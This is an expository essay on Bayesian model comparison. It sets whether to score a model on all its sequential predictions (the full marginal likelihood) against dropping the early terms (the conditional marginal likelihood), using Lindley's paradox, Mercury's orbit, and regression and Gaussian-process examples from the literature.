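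Suppose 100 observations average 0.3, so z = 3 and a conventional test rejects the null with a p-value of 0.003. Suppose also that the first observation is 0.3.

| Alternative's lead over the null, in nats | t = 1 | t = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| After the first observation | −0.32 | −4.56 |
| Gained over the next 99 | +2.47 | +2.15 |
| After all 100 | +2.15 | −2.41 |

The Bayes factor is almost 9 to 1 for the alternative at t = 1 and 11 to 1 for the null at t = 100. Both alternatives predict the last 99 observations better than the null does, so the null wins at t = 100 only because of the first term.

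Lovric (2025), in *The Bayes factor reversal paradox*, proved that whenever |z| is above 1, there is exactly one prior width t at which the Bayes factor switches from favouring one hypothesis to favouring the other. This width satisfies (1 + q) ln(1 + q) = z²q, where q = nt², and in the example it is t = 9.0. Any result significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test can therefore support either hypothesis, depending on t. For 50 observations with z = 2, the odds for the null are 0.83 at t = 0.8 and 1.47 at t = 1.5. Both are close to even, so neither is strong evidence. The choice of t matters more in Lovric's example of a trial with 5,000 observations and z = 1.96, where the odds for the null range from 0.62 at t = 0.05 to 20.7 at t = 2.

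Robert (2013), in *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox*, distinguishes two readings of the paradox. They are mathematically equivalent because, once z is fixed, the formula depends on n and t only through nt². In most discussions, the prior and z stay fixed while the sample grows. Starting from even odds with t = 1 and z = 1.96, the null reaches a posterior probability of 95% at 16,818 observations, although the p-value stays at 0.05. Robert finds this reading of little statistical interest, because z would not stay fixed if the null were false. In the example, if the average remained at 0.3, even the alternative with t = 100 would overtake the null after about 160 observations.

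In the other reading, the data stay fixed and the prior widens. Villa and Walker (2015), in *On the Mathematics of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, describe the extreme case, where an infinite prior variance always leads to selecting the null. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) calls this version Bartlett's paradox and attributes it to the order of limits, since the prior becomes infinitely wide before any data arrive.

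Robert does not consider the result paradoxical. He argues that as the prior widens, the probability it gives to any region compatible with the data shrinks towards zero, and that an alternative that is completely vague about μ should not be chosen over a definite value. Lovric concludes that Bayes factors may be a poor default measure of evidence against a point null, because they depend on the prior's scale as well as the data. Which conclusion fits depends on whether the analyst believed the prior. With t = 100, the model gave a 50% probability that the first observation would lie more than 67 units from zero. If the analyst believed that, the forecast was poor and Robert's conclusion fits, but if they chose t only to appear impartial, Lovric's fits, because the comparison depends on an arbitrary number.

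## The case for counting every term

The analyst who set t = 100 made a poor forecast of the first observation, 0.3. Defenders of the full marginal likelihood count that forecast against the model because they treat the prior as part of the model. MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, defines a model as a prior over the parameters together with a distribution over the data for each parameter value. Two analysts who use the same normal curves with different priors therefore have different models. If they fixed their priors before seeing any data, the first prediction is as fair a test of each model as any later prediction.

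Dawid reaches a similar position from forecasting in *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*, holding that a forecasting system should be assessed only on the forecasts it delivered and the outcomes that followed. This principle doesn't require equal weights, so it would allow an analyst to ignore the first few forecasts. Dawid's case for one-step-ahead scoring is that it avoids an indirect bias that remains in cross-validation, as described in the abstract of Dawid's NeurIPS tutorial, *Prequential Analysis*. In leave-one-out cross-validation, any two observations each help to predict the other.

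### The cost of spreading predictions

Suppose someone rolls a die that has 6, 12 or 60 sides and reports a 5. The probability of a 5 is 1/6, 1/12 or 1/60 respectively, so the roll favours the six-sided die over the 60-sided one by ten to one. Bayesian Spectacles' *Ockham's Razor with Polyhedral Dice* uses this example to explain Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits. A model's probabilities for all possible data sets must add up to one, so a model that allows for more data sets has less probability to give to each. It therefore gives the observed data a lower probability than a more specific model does whenever the specific one turns out right.

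The dice example has no parameters to learn, so a tenth roll would count as much as the first. When a model has parameters to learn, the loss from not yet knowing them falls on the early predictions. MacKay compares two rules for the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. One adds a fixed whole number each time. The other computes each number from the previous one, x, as cx³ + dx² + e, where c, d and e are fractions. Both fit exactly, the first by adding 4 and the second with c = −1/11, d = 9/11 and e = 23/11. MacKay lets the first number and the added number take any whole value from −50 to 50, and gives each fraction a numerator in that range and a denominator from 1 to 50. The adding rule then gives the sequence a probability of about 1 in 10,000 and the cubic rule about 2.5 in a trillion. That is a ratio of forty million to one in favour of the adding rule, or 17.5 nats.

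Both rules give the first number the same probability. The adding rule gives the second number a probability of 1/101 and predicts every later number with certainty. The cubic rule needs three steps of the sequence to determine its three fractions, so it still spreads its probability over several values for the fourth number. Both rules predict the fifth number with certainty, but the adding rule predicts 15 and the cubic rule predicts −19.9. An analyst who dropped the terms for the second, third and fourth numbers, when the cubic rule's fractions were still undetermined, would have no evidence for choosing between the rules until the fifth number appeared.

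Jefferys and Berger (1992), in *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis*, trace this argument to the Cambridge scientist Harold Jeffreys. In 1921 Jeffreys and Dorothy Wrinch proposed giving simpler laws a higher prior probability, with simplicity measured by counting parameters. Jeffreys later doubted that anyone would ever state such a rule precisely. But his significance tests penalised complexity even without the rule, because they favoured a law with many adjustable parameters only if it predicted considerably better. Jefferys and Berger say the physicist E. T. Jaynes was apparently the first to recognise this as a form of Occam's razor, in 1979. Adrian Smith and David Spiegelhalter found it independently in 1980 and called it automatic. Jefferys and Berger add that it is not fully automatic, because the analyst must still specify how the more complex law spreads its predictions.

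### Mercury's orbit

The point where Mercury comes closest to the sun, its perihelion, appears from the earth to advance by 5,599 arc-seconds a century. The slow turning of the earth's axis explains about 5,025 of these and the pull of the other planets another 531, which leaves about 43 unexplained. To account for this anomaly, nineteenth-century astronomers proposed an undiscovered planet, rings of matter around the sun, a slightly flattened sun and a change to Newton's law of gravitation. Each proposal had a quantity they could adjust to match the anomaly. Einstein's general theory of relativity, announced in 1915, had no such quantity, because its prediction followed from the theory and known values of the speed of light and the gravitational constant. Einstein therefore could not have tuned the prediction to the data, even though astronomers had known of the anomaly for decades.

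Jefferys and Berger compare the theories using figures published in 1921 by Charles Lane Poor, an astronomer who opposed relativity. Poor gave the observed anomaly as 41.6 arc-seconds, with an uncertainty equivalent to a standard deviation of about 2, and Einstein's prediction as 42.9. For the adjustable Newtonian theories, Jefferys and Berger use a normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 50, because an effect as large as 100 would have disturbed the orbits of Venus, the earth and Mars enough for astronomers to notice. The log scores are −1.82 for Einstein and −5.18 for the adjustable theory, a Bayes factor of 28.6 to 1.

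There is only one observation, so the whole Bayes factor comes from a first prediction. Jefferys and Berger show that the data favour Einstein by at least 27.76 to 1 whatever the width of the normal prior, whereas in Lindley's paradox a change in width could reverse the result. For any prior that is symmetric about zero and declines on both sides, the ratio is at least 15 to 1. A prior concentrated near 42 would lower the ratio, but astronomers had no reason to adopt one except the anomaly itself.

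Suppose astronomers had then made a second, independent measurement with the same error. The adjustable theory, updated on the first measurement, would have predicted about 41.5. If Einstein's value were correct, the adjustable theory would have trailed his by only 0.21 nats on average, compared with 3.35 nats on the first measurement. At that point, someone who wanted only to forecast Mercury's motion could have used either theory. But the scientific question was which theory to believe, and the first prediction was the informative one for answering it. Lotfi and colleagues, who criticise the marginal likelihood in other settings, accept it here because the comparison is between fixed prior hypotheses.

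Some statisticians treat priors as the rival hypotheses. Paulichen and Freguglia (2026), in *Context Tree Prior Distributions based on Node Weighting with exact Bayes Factors*, study sequences in which the next symbol depends on a varying number of earlier symbols. Their priors express beliefs about the structure of that dependence, such as how far back it reaches. They compute the marginal likelihoods exactly and use Bayes factors to compare the priors on simulated and financial market data. An analyst comparing priors would want to keep the early terms, because they depend most on the prior.

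### The coherence theorem

Fong and Holmes give an argument that does not depend on particular examples. They start with a loss l(θ, y) for each parameter value and observation, and a posterior that multiplies the prior by exp(−w × total loss), where w is a positive number that sets how fast the model learns. Ordinary Bayesian updating is the case where the loss is −log p(y | θ) and w = 1. The score for predicting yᵢ is

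log ∫ g(l(θ, yᵢ)) p(θ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) dθ,

where g is a continuous decreasing function. They call g coherent if the scores always add up to the score of the whole data set taken at once,

log ∫ g(l(θ, y₁) + … + l(θ, yₙ)) p(θ) dθ,

for every set of parameters, every prior and every n. The total is then the same in any order, and the same whether the analyst scores the observations singly or in batches. Fong and Holmes prove that the only useful choice is g(l) = exp(−wl). Under ordinary updating, g is then the likelihood, each score is a log predictive probability, and the total is the log marginal likelihood.

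The proof needs only two observations. If the prior puts all its weight on one parameter value, coherence requires g(a)g(b) = g(a + b) for any two losses a and b. The continuous decreasing functions with this property are the exponentials, exp(−λl). If the prior instead splits its weight between two parameter values, the scores add up only if the weights after the first observation are proportional to the prior times exp(−λ × loss). The model's actual weights are proportional to the prior times exp(−w × loss). These agree in general only if λ = w. The only other solution is λ = 0, which gives every prediction the same score.

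Many familiar scores are not coherent in this sense. For the uniform-prior coin model, the squared errors (1 − p)², where p is the probability given to the toss that occurred, add up to 1.084 for HHTH and 1.104 for THHH, although both sequences contain three heads and a tail.

The theorem holds whether or not the model is true, but it covers only scores of the form above. Averaging the squared error over all orderings, for example, also removes the effect of order. Dawid and Musio (2015), in *Bayesian Model Selection Based on Proper Scoring Rules*, use scores outside this family that do not change when the prior density is multiplied by a constant. The total score is then well defined even under an improper prior, and the method typically selects the true model given enough data. Fong and Holmes point out that totals from such alternatives depend on the order of the data.

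The definition of coherence also requires the total to run from the first observation to the last, so the theorem identifies the right score for an analyst who already wants to count every term. It does not show that the total measures how well the model predicts after training, and Fong and Holmes themselves recommend leaving out the early terms when choosing between models.

### Predicting from the first observation

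Some people have to rely on a model's predictions from the start. If a forecaster begins with no records and uses the model for every prediction, the total log loss is exactly minus the log marginal likelihood. An error on the first day adds as much to that total as an equal error on the four-hundredth.

The minimum description length school expresses the same total as the length of a message. Suppose a sender transmits a record of 300 heads and 100 tails. With θ fixed at its best-fitting value of 3/4, the tosses take 324.5 bits, but the receiver must already know that value to decode them. A sequential code based on the uniform prior takes 328.7 bits and needs no separate message about θ. The extra 4.2 bits are needed because the code has to learn the coin's bias from the tosses. Averaged over orderings, the first 40 predictions account for nearly half of these extra bits. Leaving out early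 terms is therefore like measuring a message's length without counting some of the bits that describe the parameters.

If a message states the parameters separately from the data, the sender must decide how precisely to state them. MacKay describes a scheme by Hinton and van Camp that avoids this decision. The sender uses spare random bits to draw a parameter value from the posterior, sends that value in a code based on the prior, and then sends the data in a code based on the value. Once the receiver has the data, they can compute the posterior and recover the random bits, which can carry another message. The total message length is −log(prior × likelihood), and the recovered bits account for −log(posterior) of it. By Bayes' rule, the difference is exactly minus the log marginal likelihood. MacKay finds code lengths useful for teaching but sees no apparent advantage in them over working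 directly with probabilities.

A forecaster starting from nothing may not know which model to use. MacKay's ideal is to use all of them, weighted by their posterior probabilities, and he distinguishes comparing models from choosing one. If model k has prior weight π(k), the mixture gives the data a probability of

π(1) p₁(y₁, …, yₙ) + π(2) p₂(y₁, …, yₙ) + ….

This sum is at least as large as the best model's term, and because it is a weighted average, it cannot exceed the probability that the best model gives to the data. Van Erven and colleagues take logarithms and conclude that the mixture's total log loss exceeds the best model's by between 0 and −log π(best), whatever the data and even if none of the models is true.

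With equal weights on the fair-coin and uniform-prior models, the mixture's log marginal likelihood can be at most 0.69 nats below that of the better model. It is 0.11 nats below the fair-coin model's on HHTH, and almost the full 0.69 below the uniform-prior model's on the 400 tosses. With 1,000 equally weighted models, the limit is 6.9 nats, however long the record is.

The guarantee applies to the total from the first observation, so it is less useful to someone who cares only about later predictions. That person could let each model learn from the first m observations, then reset the weights to π, and the same limit would hold for the remaining terms. Keeping the weights from the early terms can give a worse limit. In the Lindley example with t = 100 and even prior odds, the alternative has a weight of about 1% after the first observation. The mixture could then lose up to 4.6 nats to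 it over the next 99 observations, compared with 0.69 after a reset. Van Erven and colleagues regard this slowness to switch models as a defect of the ordinary mixture.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, give an identity for the extra cost of using some other predictor in place of a Bayesian one. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two predictions, b and q, is the average extra log loss from using q when the outcomes follow b. If the data come from the Bayesian model B, the expected excess code length of another predictor Q is

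E[L(Q) − L(B)] = E[D(b₁‖q₁)] + … + E[D(bₙ‖qₙ)],

where L is the total log loss, D is the divergence, and bᵢ and qᵢ are the two predictions of observation i. Every step has equal weight. Let B be the uniform-prior coin model and Q the fair-coin model, and consider two tosses. The predictions agree on the first toss. On the second, B gives a repeat a probability of 2/3 and Q gives it 1/2. The divergence is 0.057 nats, which is the whole expected excess.

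If the data come from another source P, the expected excess loss is the divergence of Q from P minus the divergence of B from P, both taken over the whole sequence, and it can be negative. When the coin is fair, for example, Q's expected total loss over the two tosses is 0.059 nats lower than B's. The sum of divergences is therefore the expected excess loss only for someone who believes B.

Chlon and colleagues call the identity elementary and use it to score language models. Reordering the examples in a prompt can change these models' predictions. They gave Qwen2.5-7B lists of 256 random symbols and slightly smoothed its predictions of the next one. The expected excess of these predictions was 0.020 bits with two possible symbols and 0.039 bits with four. Because these predictions come late in the sequence, they don't measure how much the model lost while learning. On shorter lists, predictions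 averaged over orderings stayed within 0.2 bits of the Bayesian reference.

### The objection from deployment

A user who trains a model on 400 records and then deploys it will never again need a prediction made from the prior alone. Lotfi and colleagues distinguish testing a hypothesis such as general relativity, which means judging a prior, from selecting a model for use, which means judging the posterior that the prior leads to. A model with a diffuse prior can score badly on the first few terms and still quickly reach a posterior that predicts better than a rival model's.

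Defenders of the full sum can reply that dropping the early terms discards evidence and requires an arbitrary cut-off. Fong and Holmes suggest training on the first 10% or 50% of the data before scoring, or on ten observations per parameter if that is less than 10% of the data, but they call the choice "situation specific". They also acknowledge that this loses full coherence, although reordering the data within the training set or within the test set still has no effect. Their comparison of the true model, a straight line, with a constant and a quadratic shows how much evidence each cut-off removes. The straight line's leads below are in nats, averaged over orderings but not scaled up to 100 observations, for a prior variance of 1.

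| Observations used only for training | Line's lead over the constant | Line's lead over the quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.56 | 1.54 |
| 10 | 2.73 | 1.02 |
| 50 | 1.78 | 0.19 |
| 90 | 0.37 | 0.02 |

The linear model ranks first at every cut-off, but the odds in its favour over the quadratic fall from 4.7:1 to almost even. The reply is therefore persuasive to an analyst who wants to know whether the true curve bends, but less so to a user who only wants good predictions from the deployed model.

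Starting from the first observation is also less neutral than the reply implies, because which observation counts as first depends on where the record begins. Suppose one analyst trains a model on ten observations and passes the posterior to a colleague, who uses it as the prior for the next 90. The colleague's full log marginal likelihood equals the first analyst's sum over all 100 observations with the first ten terms dropped.

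## The case for leaving out the early terms

The colleague who starts from someone else's posterior leaves out the early terms without meaning to. Some statisticians do so deliberately, by training every model on part of the data before scoring it. Lotfi and colleagues argue that analysts should do this when choosing a model to use.

The argument for leaving out the early terms is that the marginal likelihood measures how probable the data were under the prior, while someone choosing a model to use needs to know how probable new data are under the posterior. These two measures can rank models in opposite orders, because a prior concentrated on moderately good parameter values may predict the first observations better than a vague prior does but predict later ones worse.

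Lotfi and colleagues think the log marginal likelihood should be sensitive to the prior, because it is a measure of the prior. The mistake, in their view, is to use it as a stand-in for generalisation. They accept that this would matter less if the prior were good, but people compare models mainly when they are unsure which prior is reasonable.

### The conditional marginal likelihood

Suppose the analyst uses the first m observations only for training. The number m is the cut-off, and the sum of the remaining terms is the logarithm of the conditional marginal likelihood:

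log p(yₘ₊₁, …, yₙ | y₁, …, yₘ) = log p(yₘ₊₁ | y₁, …, yₘ) + … + log p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

= log ∫ p(yₘ₊₁, …, yₙ | θ) p(θ | y₁, …, yₘ) dθ.

The second line has the same form as the ordinary marginal likelihood, but it covers only the later data and uses the posterior from the early data as its prior. The model keeps learning after the cut-off, since each remaining term still depends on every earlier observation. A cut-off of zero gives the ordinary log marginal likelihood, and a cut-off of n − 1, averaged over orderings, gives leave-one-out cross-validation.

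In the earlier example of two priors for a normal mean, the prior with t = 1 led the prior with t = 100 by 4.10 nats on average over 100 observations. The lead falls to 0.34 nats with a cut-off of one and to 0.04 with a cut-off of ten. In the example of Lindley's paradox, a cut-off of one turns the alternative's deficit of 2.41 nats at t = 100 into a lead of 2.15.

### A Fourier regression

Lotfi and colleagues constructed a regression in which the full score favours the worse predictor. The curve is a sum of waves,

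f(x) = a₁ sin x + b₁ cos x + a₂ sin 2x + b₂ cos 2x + …,

and its order is the highest frequency included. They drew the coefficients of an order-9 curve at random, with a standard deviation of 1/d² at frequency d, so the high frequencies contributed little. They then took 100 points with x between 0 and 1 and added normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. One model had order 9 and so contained the true curve. The other had order 3 and did not. Both gave every coefficient a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1.

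The order-3 model could not represent the true curve and smoothed away real features, while the order-9 model fitted the curve much better. But the log marginal likelihood was 53.8 for order 3 and 28.9 for order 9, which gives odds of more than sixty billion to one in favour of order 3.

The learning curves, averaged over 200 orderings, explain the result. Order 3 predicted better at first, and order 9 predicted better once it had seen more than about 50 observations (60, according to a figure caption in the paper). By then order 9's full score was so far behind that it didn't overtake order 3's until the record reached 297 observations. Between those two points, the full score therefore favoured the model that was predicting worse.

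The first prediction contributes little to this deficit. Averaged over curves from the same source, order 9 scores only about 0.4 nats lower on it than order 3. Most of the deficit builds up over the following predictions, because order 9 has 12 more coefficients to learn and its prior is far too wide for them. At the ninth frequency, the prior's standard deviation is 81 times that of the source.

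Lotfi and colleagues then set the cut-off at 85 and averaged over 200 random orderings. They report a conditional score of 28.9 for the order-9 model and 11.45 for the order-3 model. The 28.9 is almost certainly an error. If the models used the true noise level, each prediction is an average of normal curves with a standard deviation of 0.1, so its density cannot exceed their peak of 3.99. A single point can therefore score at most 1.38 nats, and the 15 or 16 points after the cut-off at most 22.1. Even a forecaster who knew the true curve would average 0.88 nats a point, or 13 to 14 in all. The order-9 model's full score is also 28.9, so someone probably copied that number by mistake.

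Judging by the other results, order 9's lead in conditional score is probably nearer 2 nats than the 17 in the paper. Order 9 was 24.9 nats behind at 100 observations and drew level at about 297, so it gained about 0.13 nats per observation. At that rate, its lead over 15 observations would be about 1.9 nats and its conditional score about 13.4, close to the score of a forecaster who knew the curve. This estimate assumes that the longer record resembled the first 100 points. Even with the smaller lead, the conditional score still ranks order 9 first, as the learning curves imply it should.

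A third model had order 9 and a corrected prior, whose standard deviation at each frequency matched the source's, 1/d². After training, its predictions were almost identical to those of the first order-9 model. Its full score was comparable to order 3's, and its conditional score to order 9's. Because it matched order 3 on few observations and order 9 on many, Lotfi and colleagues reject the common advice to use small models for small data sets. Defenders of the full score can also cite this model, because it scores well above the order-9 model with the poor prior and is the better choice when data are scarce. But people comparing models by full score could only have chosen it if they had included it in the comparison.

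### Wide priors in ordinary regressions

Fong and Holmes reached the same remedy through cross-validation. In their polynomial regression, the true line was 1 + 0.5x, with noise of variance 1. All three models had the same wide prior on the intercept, so its effect largely cancels when the models are compared. The scores below use a prior variance of 10,000 on the slope and curvature. The trimmed scores are averages over a million random splits, scaled up to 100 observations.

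| Terms counted | Constant | Line | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | −158.82 | −160.81 | −166.93 |
| Last 90 | −153.80 | −150.91 | −152.30 |
| Last 50 | −153.21 | −149.68 | −150.08 |
| Last 10 | −153.06 | −149.35 | −149.53 |

The constant is 1.99 nats ahead of the true line on the full score, but the line ranks first on every trimmed score. Without the scaling, the line scores 4.6 nats lower than the constant over the first ten predictions and 2.6 nats higher over the other 90.

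The change in prior explains the reversal. When Fong and Holmes raised the variance from 1 to 10,000, the line's full score fell by 4.55 nats and the quadratic's by 9.13. These drops are close to the theoretical ln 100, or 4.61 nats, for each coefficient whose prior became 100 times as wide. With ten observations set aside for training, the same change lowered the scaled scores by only 0.14 and 0.40 nats. Those scores still penalised the unnecessary curvature by 1.39 nats, so a small cut-off can remove most of the effect of a vague prior without removing the whole penalty for complexity.

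Their second example used 332 records from a data set on diabetes among the Pima people. They compared two models that predicted diabetes from blood glucose and blood pressure, one of which also used a measure of family history. The full score favoured including family history by 1.07 nats. After they multiplied the prior variance by ten, the full score favoured leaving it out by 0.05 nats, although the posterior for its coefficient looked the same under both priors. When they trained on a tenth of the records first, the scaled lead for including family history was 1.50 nats under the first prior and 1.36 under the second.

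Fong and Holmes also suggest reporting the sum of the dropped terms separately, as an evaluation of the prior. Reporting both sums keeps all the information in the full score and lets the analyst use each for a different purpose.

### Intrinsic Bayes factors

Statisticians first left out early terms for a different purpose, to make improper priors usable, since the arbitrary constant in such a prior affects only the first terms. In 1996 James Berger and Luis Pericchi proposed intrinsic Bayes factors. The analyst trains each model on a minimal sample, the smallest that turns the improper prior into a proper posterior, and computes the Bayes factor on the remaining data. This works because the conditional marginal likelihood is also a ratio,

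p(y₁, …, yₙ) / p(y₁, …, yₘ),

and the arbitrary constant appears in both parts and cancels. The analyst then averages over the possible training samples. Fong and Holmes point out that the version that averages the logarithms has exactly the form of their own trimmed score, although they train on more observations and allow proper priors.

The Lindley example shows why the averaging matters. Suppose 100 observations have a mean of 0.3 and a sample variance of 1, the null fixes μ at 0, and the alternative has a flat prior. If the analyst trains on a single observation y, the alternative's lead over the other 99 is

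2.20 − y²/2 nats.

Training on an observation of 0.3 puts the alternative ahead by 2.15 nats. Training on one of 2.3 puts the null ahead by 0.45 nats, because the score then leaves out one of the null's worst predictions. Averaged over all 100 choices of training observation, the alternative leads by 1.66 nats, or about 5 to 1.

Gustafsson and Villani place intrinsic Bayes factors in a wider family of partial marginal likelihoods, which use some of the data to train the prior. Anthony O'Hagan's 1995 fractional Bayes factor also belongs to this family. It replaces the training sample with a small power of the whole likelihood, so the analyst does not have to choose which observations to train on. O'Hagan argued that this also made it less sensitive to outliers than scores based on minimal training samples.

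### The log predictive density score

Economists often compare forecasting models by their conditional marginal likelihood, which they call the log predictive density score. A time series has a natural order, so they train on the first part of the series and score one-step-ahead predictions of the rest, without averaging over orderings.

The usual way to estimate each term is to average the next observation's density over random draws from the posterior. Gustafsson and Villani show that this can fail badly when that observation is an outlier, as in the earlier Student-t example. Only a few draws give the outlier an appreciable density, so the average varies greatly between sets of draws. The average is unbiased, but its logarithm is too low in expectation, because an underestimate lowers the logarithm by more than an equal overestimate raises it. They find that, in a simple normal model,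 this bias grows exponentially with the squared distance between the outlier and the prediction.

Their main example is a model of US output, prices and interest rates, with 43 quarters for training and 200 for scoring. They used the score to choose, from a grid of settings, how strongly the prior pulls the coefficients towards simple values. Five runs of the usual method on the same data gave settings of 0.40, 0.80, 0.55, 0.30 and 0.45. Much of the variation came from the third quarter of 1980, when interest rates fell unexpectedly during the Federal Reserve's campaign against inflation. Even with 20,000 draws per estimate, the term for that quarter alone could differ by 4 or 5 nats between runs.

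Their solution is to estimate the log marginal likelihood of the whole record and that of the training data, and subtract. With this method, four of the five runs chose 0.55 and the other chose 0.50. It works because of an identity that holds at any fixed parameter value θ*:

p(yₜ | past) = p(yₜ | θ*, past) × p(θ* | past) / p(θ* | past and yₜ).

The outlier's density at θ* can be computed without random draws, which are needed only to estimate the two posterior densities. The analyst can choose θ* near the centre of the posterior, where those estimates are accurate. For a single ordinary observation, the subtraction is noisier than the usual method because it combines two errors. Over a long record it is less noisy, because the number of errors does not grow with the number of terms. In a version of the model with heavier tails, the total score varied between runs with a standard deviation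 of 0.14 nats, compared with 0.54 for the usual method, and took a tenth of the time to compute.

Lotfi and colleagues note that sampling can estimate the conditional score more easily than the full one, because draws from a trained posterior fit the remaining data much better than draws from the prior. This is a practical argument for a cut-off, but it is weaker when the data contain outliers, because the more reliable method then requires two ordinary marginal likelihoods, each of which includes the early terms.

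### Tuning a prior without the early terms

Tuning the prior's settings on the marginal likelihood risks overfitting, and Lotfi and colleagues expect it to cause underfitting in some cases too. Suppose the prior is a normal distribution centred on zero, the best parameter values lie far from zero, and moderately good ones lie close to it. A prior wide enough to reach the best values must also cover the poor ones in between. On a small data set, the full marginal likelihood will be higher for a narrow prior that effectively excludes the best values. A conditional score, which leaves out the early terms, depends less on the prior's width because the early data have already moved the posterior towards values that fit.

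Experiments by Lotfi and colleagues with Gaussian processes only partly support this. They generated 100 data sets from a process with a length-scale of 4, the length-scale being how far apart two inputs must be for their values to be nearly unrelated. They estimated the length-scale from the first n points of each data set, for every n up to 150. Maximising the full score gave length-scales that were too long on average, especially with fewer than 20 points, and so produced curves that were too smooth. Maximising the conditional score, which leaves out the early terms, gave almost the same result. They attribute the error to choosing a single best length-scale and ignoring the uncertainty about it, a problem that dropping terms does not correct.

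In a second experiment, the conditional score did better than the full score only when the model assumed the wrong noise level. The kernel had a parameter α, with lower values giving stronger correlations between distant points. The conditional score used a cut-off of 45 out of 50 training points and was averaged over 20 orderings. When the model assumed the true noise level, 0.1, both scores followed the log score on test data reasonably well, although both peaked at too low a value of α. When it assumed a noise level of 0.2, the conditional score still followed the test score, but the full score peaked near α = 0, where the test score was lowest. The learning curves explain the difference. The model with α = 0.001 predicted better than the one with α = 0.3 when trained on up to 15 points and worse when trained on 50 or more, yet it had the higher full score.

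They tuned deep kernel learning models on 100 to 700 points from standard regression data sets, with a cut-off at 90% of the training data. Tuning on the conditional score gave smaller test errors when data were scarce, and the gap closed as the training set grew. They also tried two transfer tasks, in which the test data come from a different source. In one, models trained on one collection of handwritten characters classified characters from another. In the other, the models estimated the angle of a person's head from photographs of people who were not in the training data.

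| Task and kernel | Tuned on the conditional score | Tuned on the full score |
|---|---|---|
| Characters, cosine kernel (accuracy, %) | 75.34 ± 0.35 | 73.06 ± 2.36 |
| Characters, normalised cosine kernel (accuracy, %) | 76.03 ± 0.57 | 75.06 ± 1.10 |
| Characters, linear kernel (accuracy, %) | 75.64 ± 0.38 | 75.97 ± 0.70 |
| Head angle, standard kernel (squared error) | 0.066 ± 0.08 | 0.12 ± 0.04 |
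| Head angle, spectral kernel (squared error) | 0.076 ± 0.05 | 0.10 ± 0.01 |

Lotfi and colleagues describe the conditional score as consistently better on these tasks, but the full score did slightly better with the linear kernel. If the ± values are standard errors over ten random starts, as the paper labels them, all five differences are smaller than one standard error of the difference, so the transfer results are weak evidence. The regressions with few data points support the claim better, as do the image-classifier experiments, although the classifier experiments rely on approximate scores. The abstract calls the conditional marginal likelihood a "partial remedy".

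### What a cut-off costs

No theory fixes the cut-off, and practice varies. Berger and Pericchi's minimal samples contain one or two observations in the simplest problems. Gustafsson and Villani trained on 18% of their record. Fong and Holmes's defaults go up to 50%. Lotfi and colleagues mostly used 80% to 90%, and found that later cut-offs gave better deep kernel models, though the results did not depend strongly on the choice. In the Fourier regression, the cut-off could change which order is favoured. Training on half the points would probably favour order 9, but training on a tenth would leave in about 40 of the predictions on which order 3 was ahead, and might still favour order 3.

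The cut-off also determines how heavily the score penalises an extra parameter. Suppose again that the null fixes a normal mean at 0 and the alternative gives it a flat prior. After k observations, the alternative predicts with a variance of 1 + 1/k. If the sample variance is 1, its squared error averaged over all splits is also 1 + 1/k. Adding up the terms after the cut-off and scaling the sum to n observations gives the alternative a lead of

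z²/2 − ½ − ½ · n/(n − m) · ln(n/m),

where z is √n times the sample mean. The alternative wins when z is far enough from zero. The table gives the approximate chance of that for 100 observations, along with two full scores that use proper priors.

| Score | Distance of z from zero needed | Alternative wins if the true mean is 0 | Alternative wins if the true mean is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All terms, t = 100 | 3.72 | 0.02% | 24% |
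| All terms, t = 1 | 2.16 | 3% | 80% |
| Last 99, flat prior | 2.38 | 2% | 73% |
| Last 90, flat prior | 1.89 | 6% | 87% |
| Last 50, flat prior | 1.54 | 12% | 93% |
| Last 10, flat prior | 1.43 | 15% | 94% |

A later cut-off makes the score more likely to detect a real effect, but also more likely to add a useless parameter. More data do not help if the analyst always trains on the same share of the record, because the required distance stays the same. Training on half the data adds the useless parameter about 12% of the time, however long the record. Fong and Holmes cite a related 1993 result by Jun Shao, that leave-one-out cross-validation does not reliably find the true linear model even with unlimited data. Cross-validation does so only if the held-out share approaches the whole data set. The useless parameter may hardly affect prediction, since its coefficient is close to zero when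 estimated from many observations, but it matters to a scientist who wants to know whether the effect exists. With t = 1, the full score finds the effect 80% of the time and adds the useless parameter 3% of the time, so an analyst with a sensible prior has little to gain from a cut-off.

Leaving out terms also makes the comparison noisier. If the differences between two models' scores vary independently from one observation to the next, scaling up the last ten terms of a single ordering to represent 100 observations gives a total with about three times the standard deviation of the full sum. Averaging over splits removes much of this noise but takes more computation. Fong and Holmes used a million random splits for each estimate, and their largest simulation error still grew from 0.002 nats with 90 scored observations to 0.023 with ten. A forecaster with a single time series can't average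 this way, because the observations have only one usable order.

Fong and Holmes warn that the average over splits may be unstable, because a few splits can give terrible scores, and suggest a median or trimmed mean as an alternative. The risk is small for the uniform-prior coin. With 200 heads and 200 tails, and half of the 400 tosses used for training, the score on the other half is −139.0 nats when the training set is balanced and −274.7 nats when it is all heads or all tails. But fewer than one split in 10¹¹⁸ is that extreme, and nearly all the others score within about 2 nats of the balanced one. The average could be less stable for a model whose predictions become confident more quickly.

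### The defenders' replies

Defenders of the full score can say that a cut-off treats the early data inconsistently. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two models after n observations are the odds after m observations multiplied by the conditional Bayes factor. An analyst who starts from even odds and reads the conditional Bayes factor as the final odds has let the first m observations change the parameters but not the odds between the models. Fong and Holmes's loss of full coherence has the same cause. Two analysts with the same models, priors and data can disagree because they trained on different observations, as with the values 0.3 and 2.3 above.

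Someone who only wants good predictions can accept this, because they are not trying to state the odds that a model is true. The reply is stronger when the goal is to assign a probability to a hypothesis. The early observations are then as much evidence as the later ones, and discarding their terms requires a reason to distrust the prior that produced them.

*On Bayesian Model Selection*, an ICLR blog post responding to Lotfi and colleagues, argues that the right score depends on how someone will use the model. If several models would eventually predict equally well, the full score favours the one whose prior lets it learn with the least loss along the way, which is useful when data are scarce. The post still concludes that the full score is rarely right for model selection, because people seldom deploy an untrained model.

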